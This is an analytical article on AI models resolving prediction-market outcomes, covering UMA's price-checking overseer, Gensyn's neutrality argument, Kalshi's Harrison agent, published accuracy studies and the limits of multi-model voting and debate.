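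Designers also have to choose what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Polymarket can split the payout evenly, at 50 cents a share. In a prototype from a Chainlink hackathon, the market becomes invalid if the model reports less than 80 percent confidence, and everyone gets a refund. An even split can move a lot of money between traders. Someone who bought Yes at 20 cents gains 30 cents a share, and someone who bought No at 80 cents loses 30 cents, whereas both break even with a refund.

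### Should the resolver look at the price?

The overseer marks an answer unsafe if the live price implies at least 85 percent confidence in the opposite outcome. A Yes answer is unsafe when Yes shares trade at 15 cents or less, and a No answer is unsafe when they trade at 85 cents or more.

The market price is a useful check because traders have money at stake and many of them watch the event. If the solver picks an outcome that traders consider almost impossible, it has probably made a mistake. UMA gives the examples of a bad price from Binance and a garbled sports feed, which a program would otherwise report as fact. The check would probably also have caught the error in the baseball market that paid out on the losing team.

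Whether 85 percent is a sensible threshold depends on how accurate the solver is. Suppose Yes trades at 10 cents, the price is a fair estimate of the truth, and the solver answers Yes. If the solver is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true, and its errors have nothing to do with the traders' errors, the chance that Yes is correct is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

so the overseer should reject the answer. If the solver is right 95 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.68, and the overseer would reject an answer that is more likely right than wrong. The break-even point comes when the traders' confidence equals the solver's accuracy. A threshold of 85 percent therefore suits a solver that is right about 85 percent of the time, and a better solver needs a higher one. False alarms would cost little if the solver only had to try again, but under UMA's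 design a correct answer keeps failing until the price moves.

This calculation assumes that the price estimates the truth, but after an event the price mostly reflects how traders expect the ruling to go. In the market on Zelensky's suit, the overseer would have rejected a Yes whenever Yes shares traded at 15 cents or less, regardless of the photographs. That rule would help the bot agree with the token holders but make it a poor check on them.

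If the AI gave the final ruling, the check against the market price would also be circular, because traders would be forecasting the ruling of a system that uses their forecast. Once Yes shares passed 85 cents for any reason, the system could no longer return No, so a large trader would have an incentive to push the price above that level.

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* argues more broadly against such checks. Gensyn, a company that builds blockchain infrastructure for AI, wants a resolver to be "credibly neutral", meaning that, given the facts and the state of the world, its answer must not depend on who holds which position, how much money is at stake or the current price. Gensyn adds that a resolver must also be accurate, since even a potato would be neutral in this sense. UMA's bot fails the neutrality condition by design, because a change in price can change its answer.

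Gensyn illustrates the benefit of neutrality with a system in which an AI reports an outcome and token holders can overturn it. Write *e* for the AI's error rate and *t* for the share of the vote needed to overturn a report. An attacker who wants a false outcome needs a share of *t* to overturn a correct report, but only about 1 − *t* to protect a wrong one. Gensyn measures vulnerability as the larger of

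(1 − *e*) × (1 − *t*) and *e* × *t*

which is smallest when *t* = 1 − *e*. For an AI that errs 5 percent of the time, the best threshold is 95 percent and the vulnerability is 0.0475. If attackers can influence the AI's report, no threshold guarantees a figure below 0.5.

The improvement has a serious weakness, because under a 95 percent threshold anyone with slightly more than 5 percent of the vote can protect a wrong report. In most UMA disputes, the ten largest wallets hold over half of the votes, so at least one of them could do this alone. Removing the price check wouldn't make an AI fully neutral if it searches the web, because the results may include articles about the odds and posts by traders.

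### The Strategy market, step by step

The market on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin shows where interpretation enters this process. According to Galaxy (2026), a crypto financial firm that held Yes shares, the market would resolve to Yes if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on May 31, 2026. The primary source was information from the company and the blockchain, with credible reporting as a backup. On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31.

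The way an AI restates the question could favor one side. "Did Strategy sell any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. on May 31?" leads to Yes, while "Had any of the named sources confirmed a sale by 11:59 p.m. on May 31?" leads to No, because the first applies the deadline to the sale and the second applies it to the confirmation. A question transformer would probably produce the first version, which is closer to the original wording. It would do so before receiving any evidence, and the later components might never evaluate the alternative.

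The search could also decide the case. If the gatherer accepted only pages published by the deadline, perhaps to exclude irrelevant news, it would miss the filing and find no sale. Without that limit, it would find the filing easily. Blockchain records would help less, because they show coins moving between addresses but not whether the owner sold them.

Strategy sold bitcoin before the deadline and disclosed the sale in a filing afterwards. Those facts are simple, but the criteria are hard to apply because Polymarket added a note to the market at 1 p.m. on June 1, after the filing: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." An AI that received only the original criteria would probably rule Yes, while one that treated the note as binding would rule No.

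A third AI might also receive Polymarket's general rules, under which clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". It would have to decide whether the note explained the deadline or changed it. Galaxy considers it a retroactive change. A reasonable argument for the note is that a market has to end at some point, and a hidden sale could come to light months after a No payout. But the filing appeared before anyone proposed an outcome, so counting it would not have reopened a settled market. The original criteria named sources without requiring them to report by the deadline, so Yes is the more natural reading.

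The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6 percent of the voting power supported No. Galaxy attributes such votes to UMA's voters treating Polymarket's notes as binding, and says they have never overturned one, which is doubtful given the minerals ruling of 2025. Still, many voters probably did defer to the note, in which case the vote is weak evidence of how they read the original criteria. One trader had a lot at stake, having bought about 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents after the filing. Contracts in the same series with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved to Yes without a dispute, because both the sale and its disclosure fell before those dates.

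The result of UMA's price check in this market would have depended heavily on timing. Yes shares traded at 10 cents before the filing, rose to about 80 cents after it and fell below 1 cent within seconds of the note. If a solver had read the filing before the price moved, the overseer would have rejected its Yes. Either answer would have passed at 80 cents, but only No would have passed after the note.

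According to Galaxy, the first proposal also came after the note, so the bot would have started when Yes was no longer an acceptable answer. If the solver had answered Yes four times, the overseer would have marked the market "too early", although the deadline had passed and neither side was asking for more time.

### What role does the AI have?

The harm an AI resolver's error can do depends on its role. An adviser suggests an answer to the people who decide. A proposer submits an answer that becomes final if nobody objects. A disputer can challenge an answer but can't replace it alone. A juror casts one vote among several, so its error matters only if enough other jurors make it too. If the AI is the final judge and makes an error, the wrong traders get paid unless someone can intervene.

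The role also affects which answer the AI has reason to give. An adviser in the Strategy market could have explained both readings and left the choice to someone else. A proposer had to choose one, and would have lost its $750 bond by choosing Yes. Developers who want to protect that bond will train or prompt the system to predict UMA's voters, even where the market's criteria support a different answer. A final judge doesn't need to predict anyone, but it has to decide for itself what the deadline means.

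UMA designed its bot to propose outcomes and describes its aim as a system where "AI proposes and humans decide." Most proposals are never disputed, so the AI would handle the routine work and in effect give the final ruling in those markets. Human oversight would depend on someone noticing an error within two hours and deciding that it is worth posting a bond to dispute it.

### Which platforms use AI to resolve markets?

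Kalshi uses AI to check market outcomes, but its staff make the final decision. The Paypers, summarizing a Bloomberg interview with Kalshi's cofounder Luana Lopes Lara, reported in June 2026 that the company had built an agent called Harrison on Anthropic's Claude. One employee enters a market's outcome, another determines it independently, and Harrison checks whether both match its own answer. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, get an additional review that can include the chief regulatory officer.

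This arrangement is most useful if Harrison catches errors that both employees miss. Lopes Lara doesn't say how often that happens. If the employees see Harrison's suggestion before they answer, they may follow it, which would make three matching answers weaker evidence than they appear.

Harrison also reviews contracts for ambiguous wording before Kalshi lists them. In a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros", Kalshi settled on No because the executive said "Warner Brothers". A reviewer might have caught that problem in advance, as well as the one in the Strategy market, where it was unclear whether the date of the event or the date of its confirmation counted. Galaxy recommends that platforms state from the start which date counts. An AI adviser could ask for this before anyone has placed a bet, when neither answer would cost a trader money.

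Polymarket gives language models no formal role in its rulings, as far as its published rules show. Chainlink's *The Mechanics of a Prediction Market Oracle* says that Polymarket and Chainlink are "exploring" ways to settle questions more subjective than price movements, but this is still only a plan. The AI-generated timelines that Columbia Journalism Review examined carry a notice that they play "no role in how this market resolves."

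Bots already propose and dispute outcomes on Polymarket. Polymarket Guide's *Landscape* lists bots of both kinds but doesn't say that they use language models, and a simple program connected to a sports feed could do much of this work. People can also consult a chatbot before they propose an answer or vote, so language models may already influence rulings without having a formal role.

In July 2025, UMA's bot was posting its answers only on the social network X, without staking money on them. There is no public sign that it has submitted real proposals since. The proposer whitelist was an obstacle, because admission required a record of recent proposals, which a bot can't build by posting on X. UMA could have an approved proposer submit the bot's answers instead. An AI that disputed proposals would not need to be on the whitelist.

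Gensyn has gone further with Delphi, a small prediction market where AI models give the rulings. Gensyn (2026) announced the launch on April 22, 2026. At that stage, only invited users could create markets, but anyone could trade, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Gensyn said that the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would stay fixed so that others could rerun a ruling. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* later described the platform as live on the company's main blockchain network, with AI judges settling markets. This is live use of AI as a judge, though the evidence comes mainly from Gensyn. The company's proposal to let a supermajority of token holders overturn an AI's ruling is a separate design.

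Delphi also lets AI agents trade, and Gensyn uses the term "closed loop" for AI traders pricing outcomes that AI judges resolve. If the traders and the judge use similar models, they may misread the same criteria in the same way. The price would then predict the ruling well but the event poorly. A price check like UMA's would offer little protection, because the traders would probably have made the same mistake as the judge.

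Other examples are mostly announcements and prototypes. Chaos Labs' *Edge Proofs* presented an AI-powered oracle planned for OutcomeMarket, the trading firm Wintermute's market on the 2024 US election, but the announcement is not evidence that a model later settled any bets. Hall's proposal for a model committed to the blockchain would also create a final judge, but it is a design for others to build. AI jurors are at a similar stage. Chainlink has suggested having several models rule independently and combining their answers, though it warns that models trained on similar data may share biases.

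## How often is an AI resolver right?

In published tests, AI resolvers have matched the official outcome in roughly 70 to 95 percent of cases. The rate depends on the model and, even more, on which questions the testers picked. Most of these tests compare the AI's answer with the outcome the platform paid out on, so they measure agreement with the platform, which equals accuracy only if the platform was always right.

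### Ordinary markets

Chainlink ran its GPT-4o system on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets that each had more than $100,000 in trading, and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the recorded outcome. The system scored 89.3 percent, which means about 178 errors. It got 99.7 percent right in sports, 85.0 percent in crypto and 84.3 percent in politics. This is an early result, and a current model would probably do better than GPT-4o. The gap between categories may well remain even if accuracy improves, because a league publishes one final score that everybody repeats, while a political negotiation may have no clear end.

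A score like 89.3 percent also depends on the mix of questions. If the system was about 85 percent accurate outside sports, sports made up a little under a third of Chainlink's sample. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post from early 2026, puts sports at 81 percent of Kalshi's monthly trading volume and 37 percent of Polymarket's. With those shares as weights and the same accuracy in each category, the system would score about 97 percent on Kalshi and 90 percent on Polymarket.

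Counting every market equally ignores how much money is traded in each. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that political markets make up 4 percent of all markets but 36 percent of trading volume. Suppose a resolver is right 84.3 percent of the time on political markets and 95 percent of the time on all others. Its overall accuracy is 94.6 percent if every market counts equally, but 91.1 percent if markets are weighted by trading volume.

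Chainlink doesn't report how a trivial rule, such as always answering No, would have done on the same outcomes. That rule would be right about 74 percent of the time on a random sample of Polymarket's Yes/No markets. If it did equally well on Chainlink's crypto markets, it would have made about 26 errors per 100 markets, compared with 15 for the GPT-4o system. The system's 85 percent accuracy would then be a useful improvement, but much less impressive than it sounds without the comparison.

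UMA has published self-reported accuracy figures for its Optimistic Truth Bot, without a sample size. According to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025), an early prototype was right about 60 percent of the time, which UMA considered too low to use. The later bot was right about 78 percent of the time across all markets, and about 95 percent when UMA left out early or ambiguous cases. Kota cites a figure of about 90 percent for the same bot.

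The omitted cases must have made up at least 18 percent of the total to pull the average down from 95 to 78, even if the bot got all of them wrong. If it got half of them right, they made up about 38 percent. Whether the 95 percent is a fair estimate of the accuracy traders would have received depends on who sorted the cases. It is if the bot itself recognized the doubtful ones and declined to answer. If UMA's staff sorted the markets afterwards, a bot in actual use would not have that help. UMA's explanation suggests that the bot itself declined, but the caption of its chart attributes the 95 percent to "specialized markets", which suggests that the markets were selected by type.

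Whitelisted human proposers are more accurate than the bot, again by UMA's own count. They make about 3 errors per 1,000 proposals, and other people make about 142. The bot makes 50 by its better figure and 220 by its worse one. The comparison somewhat favors people, because they can choose which markets to propose on and skip the doubtful ones. But the bot had an advantage too, because it started only after a human had made a proposal.

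The bot's low running cost doesn't make up for this difference. Kota puts that cost at roughly half a cent per ruling. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a person's check costs $1 to $4, based on 5 to 20 minutes of work at $12 an hour. But a proposer that is right 95 percent of the time and loses a $750 bond for every error needs a reward of about $39 per correct answer to break even, and the bot saves at most about a tenth of that in labor.

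These samples show little about how well a resolver handles disputes, because disputes are so rare. Polymarket says 0.2 percent of its contracts go to a token vote. A resolver that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score 99.8 percent. UMA gave a higher dispute rate of about 1.3 percent in August 2025, which includes disputes that never decided a market. At that rate, a resolver that got every disputed contract wrong and the rest right would still score 98.7 percent.

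### Disputed markets

Wen and colleagues tested models only on disputed markets. They collected 558 disputed events, kept the 259 that had reached a final outcome, and asked five models with web search to rule on each under Polymarket's rulebook. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreed with the final outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
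| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.58%) | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.19%) | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.03%) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.38%) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 (71.43%) | 86.10% |

The best model differed from the official outcome in 27 of the 259 markets sampled. The top three are too close to rank, since only four markets separate them and the margin of error is almost four percentage points either way. Both versions of GPT-4o did clearly worse, which fits the view that Chainlink's figures understate what later models can do.

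A model that answers consistently can still be wrong. GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer on all three runs in 86 percent of markets but agreed with the official outcome in only 71 percent. Asking again helps with random errors, but not when the model misreads a rule the same way each time. Inconsistency is also a problem, because the choice of run could decide who gets paid. Standard GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 36 percent of markets.

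The sample is probably easier than it looks. Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical history of a disputed market. In a market with this history, nobody challenged the second proposal, so token holders didn't decide the outcome, but the researchers still count it as UMA's decision. They don't say how many of the 259 markets had this history.

Many such cases were easy to resolve by the time the market settled. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 1,792, or 54 percent, came out as "too early". If someone proposes a winner during the last quarter of a game, the voters will reject the proposal, but an hour later the score is public and a model can get the market right by looking it up. The agreement rate could be well below 89.58 percent on markets where the token holders had to decide the outcome themselves, and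 that rate is more relevant for anyone who wants to replace them.

The models may also have found the rulings. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but report no filter that enforced this, and the rulings were already public when the test took place. Suppose a model came across the ruling in 30 percent of the markets and copied it. Its agreement rate in the other 70 percent would then be

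(0.896 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.85

and if it found the ruling in half of them, 0.79. Nobody knows the true share. A model may also remember an outcome from its training. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, recommend testing forecasting models on questions that were still open during training. For a resolver, the equivalent would be to record its answer while the dispute is still going on and then wait for the vote.

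Wen and colleagues give no score for a trivial rule either, and the 74 percent from ordinary markets doesn't apply here. Of the votes Liu and colleagues counted, 823 came out as Yes, 640 as No and 68 as unknown, so always answering No would have matched only 42 percent. These counts leave out how the "too early" markets eventually ended, and the final share of No outcomes could be anywhere from 19 to 73 percent. Even 73 percent is well below 89.58 percent, so the best models did more than repeat one answer.

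A tougher comparison would be a rule that picks whichever outcome traders favored the day before the ruling. In the market on Zelensky's suit, that rule would have picked No, as the voters did, without using any evidence about what he wore. If the rule matched UMA in 90 percent of disputes, a language model with the same score would be no better at predicting the vote. The model might still interpret the criteria better, but an agreement rate can't show that.

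### When the official answer may be wrong

The official answer in a disputed market often comes from a token vote, and some of the voters may have bet on the outcome. Agreement with that answer can therefore be a poor measure of an AI's accuracy, depending on how often the voters are wrong and whether the AI makes the same mistakes.

Suppose each of the 259 markets had one correct answer, Yes or No, and the official outcome was wrong in 10 percent of them. If the best model made all the same mistakes, it was right in only 79.6 percent of the markets (the 89.58 percent where it agreed with the official outcome, minus the 10 percent where both were wrong). If it made none of them, it was right in 99.6 percent. An agreement rate of 89.58 percent is therefore consistent with the model being right about 10 percentage points less often than the token holders or about 10 points more often.

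If the model's errors had nothing to do with the official ones, its accuracy *a* would satisfy

*a* × 0.9 + (1 − *a*) × 0.1 = 0.896

which gives 99.5 percent. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. The model and the voters read the same news reports, and the model may have read about the vote.

The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the real figure may be much lower. Astral Codex Ten reviewed several notorious disputes and considered only one, the market on the Ukrainian minerals deal, a real breakdown of the oracle. Liu and colleagues also use that market as their example of a wrong settlement. An AI that correctly ruled No on it would have been marked wrong in a test scored against the official outcomes.

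In the other cases that Astral Codex Ten describes, the rules were ambiguous and people disagreed in good faith. Liu and colleagues exclude such markets from their analysis because the markets may have no single correct answer. Their examples are the disputes over Zelensky's suit and Strategy's bitcoin sale. If they are right, an accuracy rate for these markets means little, whoever gives the ruling. Researchers could still measure whether a model interprets a phrase consistently across similar markets, or whether experienced lawyers find its interpretation defensible.

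A small study would be more informative than another agreement rate. Several lawyers could read the 27 markets where DeepSeek and the official outcome differed and judge which answer the criteria support, without knowing which was DeepSeek's. At 20 minutes per market, this would take each lawyer nine hours. They would also have to read a sample of the markets where the two agreed, because both could be wrong.

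### Questions without money at stake

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus post the same kinds of questions as prediction markets but don't let people bet on the answers. AI developers use such questions to test their models and, increasingly, to train them. Developers need thousands of questions, and people are slow at writing and resolving them, so AI systems now do both.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* audits in detail one such system, built by the company FutureSearch. The system wrote 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts in autumn 2025 and kept 1,499 after filtering. In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stepped in when they disagreed. Both models are more than a year newer than GPT-4o.

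An expert forecaster found four errors in 100 of these rulings. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 9.8 percent. This is better evidence of accuracy than the Polymarket tests, because the expert researched the answers instead of copying them from a platform. But the estimate rests on one person, who had AI assistance and whose own error rate nobody measured.

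One of the four errors was a Yes that should have been No, and another was a No that should have been Yes. In the other two, the system answered questions that the expert had annulled as impossible to resolve. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions in all, and the system caught only one of them. Across all 1,499 questions, the system annulled 5, while the expert's rate would imply about 45. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none, which the researchers attribute to Gemini accepting search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source.

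The right answer in a dispute is often "too early". A model that nearly always answers Yes or No would therefore get many disputes wrong, even if it were excellent at questions that have a clear answer.

The system also had difficulty establishing that something had not happened, which matters because 70.6 percent of its rulings were No. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list by the end of 2025. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong, because the absence of reports proves little about an obscure administrative act. A person would have searched the sanctions list itself, but most current agents have trouble with search forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDFs.

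The choice of model matters. Another question was whether the US transportation department would list any road-safety grants on a certain web page between October 15 and December 31. Gemini 3 Pro checked the page in January and based its ruling on a "last updated" date within that period. Opus 4.5 either recognized that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right months.

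FutureSearch's questions were also easier to resolve than those in an average market, because the system kept a question only if another AI agent rated it "very certainly" resolvable by an agent. The error rate of about 5 percent applies to these filtered questions.

Errors of this size can distort the comparisons the questions are meant for, because wrong rulings most hurt the scores of forecasters who were confident and right. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1, No counts as 0 and a lower score is better. If the truth is No and a model gave the event a probability *p*, its penalty should be *p*². If the resolver wrongly says Yes, the penalty becomes (1 − *p*)², which is higher by 1 − 2*p*. The penalty rises by 0.8 for a model that gave 10 percent, but by only 0.2 for one that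 gave 40 percent.

If 2 percent of the rulings are reversed, the confident model's average score worsens by 0.016. FutureSearch's two best forecasters, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, were 0.015 apart (0.134 against 0.149). Random errors would worsen both scores about equally and leave the ranking unchanged. But the three agents that resolved the questions also ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and a forecaster built on the same model as the resolver may share its mistakes and get credit for them. There's no evidence that this happened. The larger models from OpenAI and Google also beat the same companies' smaller models, as one would expect if the questions measured skill.

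Using a language model to resolve prediction markets undermines one of the main reasons for testing AI on them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that used market questions because an outside oracle records the answer, so the results don't depend on a language model acting as judge.

Training uses too many questions for people to check. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained one comparison model on 52,183 questions that a language model had written from news articles. Verifying the answers would take a person about 11,300 hours at 13 minutes each, the average in FutureSearch's audit. If 4.9 percent were wrong, the model would learn from about 2,600 false outcomes, though the error rate could easily differ because the questions were written differently.

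*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a smaller set of questions with better protection against leaks. A language model wrote questions that would resolve within three to seven days, and the researchers resolved them only after that. The answers didn't exist when the questions were written, so the model couldn't have memorized them. This method doesn't catch wrong resolutions, and a model rewarded for matching a resolver's mistakes will learn to predict those mistakes.

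### Could AI prevent disputes?

If AI has trouble with ambiguous markets, it might be more useful for drafting the rules before anyone has traded. Astral Codex Ten discusses a proposal to train language models on well-written rules and have them draft the criteria for new markets. A model could list pages of unusual cases that no employee would have the patience to write out. According to the post, however, a model will eventually make something up, and nobody can specify every possible state of the world in advance.

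The second experiment by Wen and colleagues seems to count against this idea, since the best of four models identified disputed markets from their rules only 57 percent of the time. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54 percent, Qwen Max 47 percent and GPT-4o 40 percent. Random guessing on 1,098 markets would almost always score within three or four points of 50 percent, so GPT-4o did significantly worse than chance. Reversing all of its answers would have given 60 percent, better than any of the four models. The rules therefore do contain some information about future disputes, but GPT-4o's answers tended to be the opposite of what that information indicated. The researchers don't discuss this result.

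Even so, none of these models would be practical for predicting disputes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of them, flagged 34 percent of the disputed markets and about 20 percent of the others. The test set was balanced, but disputes are rare among all the events that Wen and colleagues collected. Across that full collection, the same rates would produce about 28,000 warnings and catch 189 disputes, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 150 flagged markets to find one that led to a dispute.

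Closing the gaps in every market's rules could reduce the number of disputes, even if nobody can predict which markets will be disputed. A dispute needs a gap in the rules, an event that falls into the gap and somebody with enough money at stake to object. If most markets have gaps, no reader could tell beforehand which ones will be disputed.

Some gaps are obvious from the text. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on which AI model would be "top-ranked" on April 30, 2026. The rule didn't name a leaderboard or an organization to do the ranking, so the researchers excluded the market from their trading experiment. Any competent drafter, human or AI, would have asked which ranking counted. But no one could have told from the text whether the contract would lead to a dispute, because that depended on whether the leaderboards disagreed that day.

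A more careful rule could also have helped with Kalshi's market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Kalshi had promised to settle when a major news outlet published the figure. The New York Times printed preliminary numbers without labeling them as such, then reported a higher figure the next day. Kalshi kept to the earlier one. Adding the word "final" to the criteria would probably have prevented the dispute.

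More detailed criteria don't always prevent disputes, and a model that writes long definitions gives traders more phrases to argue over. Polymarket's market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In January 2026, US forces bombed the country and captured its president, and Washington announced that it would run Venezuela. The market resolved to No, and traders who had bet on Yes objected. The definition had shifted the argument from the meaning of "invade" to intentions, which are harder to observe.

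FutureSearch's questions offer some evidence of how well AI drafts criteria. The researchers estimate that 3.9 percent of the questions required annulment, compared with about 8 percent historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions. But the estimate's 95 percent interval is 1.1 to 8.4 percent, so the true rates may be equal. The system also discarded nine out of ten drafts, and its questions ran for three months at most, which left less time for unexpected events. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions in advance rejected 12 (8 percent) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

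One of the three annulments in the audit happened because a government shutdown stopped an agency from collecting the data, which no drafter could be expected to foresee. The other two happened because the AI had named sources that didn't publish the figures the question depended on, which is close to the failure that Astral Codex Ten predicted. If money were at stake, traders would argue about which substitute source to accept. A drafter could avoid this by checking that each source has last month's figure before the market goes live.

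Better rules can solve only part of the problem, because a proposer can answer too early even when the criteria are clear. More detailed criteria might make this worse if proposers don't read to the end.

Polymarket could test the idea directly by adding AI-expanded criteria to a random half of its new markets and comparing the dispute rates. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, it would need about 12,000 markets in each half. That is a small share of the more than two million markets it has had.

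## Do several models judge better than one, and when should a human take over?

If a single model gets one ruling in ten wrong, a platform could ask several models and go with the majority. It could also have the models read one another's arguments before they vote, or let them settle only the cases they agree on and send the rest to a person. In May 2026, Kota tested all three on the same set of Kalshi questions. Voting was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single model, while voting after a round of debate was about six points less accurate than that model. Selecting cases worked much better. The models agreed and reported high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and they were right on 97.87 percent of those.

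### Three models, one set of evidence

The questions came from KalshiBench, a public collection of Kalshi markets with their official outcomes. Kota kept the 1,189 that closed in or after May 2025, so the models were unlikely to know the answers from training. Kalshi had settled 59 percent of them as No, so a resolver that always answered No would score 59 percent. For each question, the search engine Exa retrieved up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date, and every model received the same ones. Each model then answered Yes or No, with an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1.

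Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The third was from OpenAI, but it is unclear which model it was, because it appears as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and as GPT-4o in its tables. DeepSeek was right on 82.42 percent of the questions, the OpenAI model on 82.34 percent and Llama on 81.24 percent. A simple majority vote of the three was right on 82.93 percent. Kota also weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence, so that one model with high confidence could outweigh two with low confidence, which raised accuracy to 83.43 percent.

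Results varied far more between categories than between methods. These are the percentages of correct rulings in the categories with at least 50 questions:

| Category | Questions | Best single model | Confidence-weighted vote | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 269 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 82.9 |
| Elections | 80 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 85.0 |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 79.6 |
| Mentions | 52 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
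| Politics | 311 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 73.0 |
| Crypto | 59 | 67.8 | 66.1 | 59.3 |
| Companies | 50 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 68.0 |

The column for the best single model somewhat overstates how well one model would do, since it picks the winner in each category after the results are known. Most of the gain from voting came from politics, about ten questions. In elections, one model sometimes had the right answer and the other two outvoted it. Debate beat voting on questions about companies, but only by five questions out of 50.

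Kota calls the overall gain from weighted voting statistically significant but shows no test of it. The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone, an advantage that chance would produce roughly one time in ten. The error rates in the paper imply that the other two models outvoted DeepSeek about 44 times, and that the simple majority was right in about 25 of those cases and DeepSeek in about 19. The evidence is also weaker than the number of questions suggests. The 1,189 questions come from only 703 markets, because Kalshi splits a market such as "Which company will go public?" into a separate question for each company.

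### Why a majority adds so little

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than its members if each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. For three judges who are each right with probability *p*, the chance that at least two are right is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which is 0.91 when *p* is 0.82. All three would be wrong together only 0.6 percent of the time, or about 7 times in 1,189 questions.

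In Kota's data, all three models were wrong together 114 times. Llama was wrong on 77 percent of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong, but on only 19 percent of questions overall. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always failed on the same questions. Even a method that always picked the right answer when at least one model gave it would have reached only 90.4 percent accuracy.

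Some of this overlap comes from the shared evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten articles mentioned it, so all three models answered No. Separate searches might have prevented that error, but they would have helped less with a question about whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The models had the relevant figures, which added up to about $825 billion, but all three answered No because no article explicitly confirmed that a bill had become law.

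Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to express such overlap as a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kota's three models, with an average correlation of 0.60, are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This task resembles deciding whether a news report satisfies a market's criteria. The models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figure for people who labeled the same sentences was 5.8.

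The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time on this task, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli trained them on the correct answers.

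Legal questions produce similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option.

An operator may not know in advance which model will be best, and a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one. But a panel may be no better than a single good model, and choosing models from different companies only partly fixes the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Designers can't count on better models to solve the problem either, because the errors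 of more accurate models overlap more, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

### Did debate cause the fall in accuracy?

In Kota's debate experiment, each of the three models first answered alone. It then saw the other two models' answers and reasoning, without the models' names, and could change its answer before the final vote. The final vote was right on 76.11 percent of the questions, while a simple majority vote without debate got 81 more questions right.

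Kota attributes the fall to "persuasive error propagation", in which one model's confident but wrong explanation leads another to abandon a correct answer. A model can check each step of another's argument in arithmetic, but not when the evidence is ambiguous, so a bad argument may look as good as a sound one.

However, the models revised only 88 of their 3,567 first-round answers, changing 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two correct answers can't explain a fall of 81 questions. The OpenAI model lost ten correct answers overall, and Kota suggests that it was vulnerable because its errors overlapped least with the others', but a loss of that size could easily be chance.

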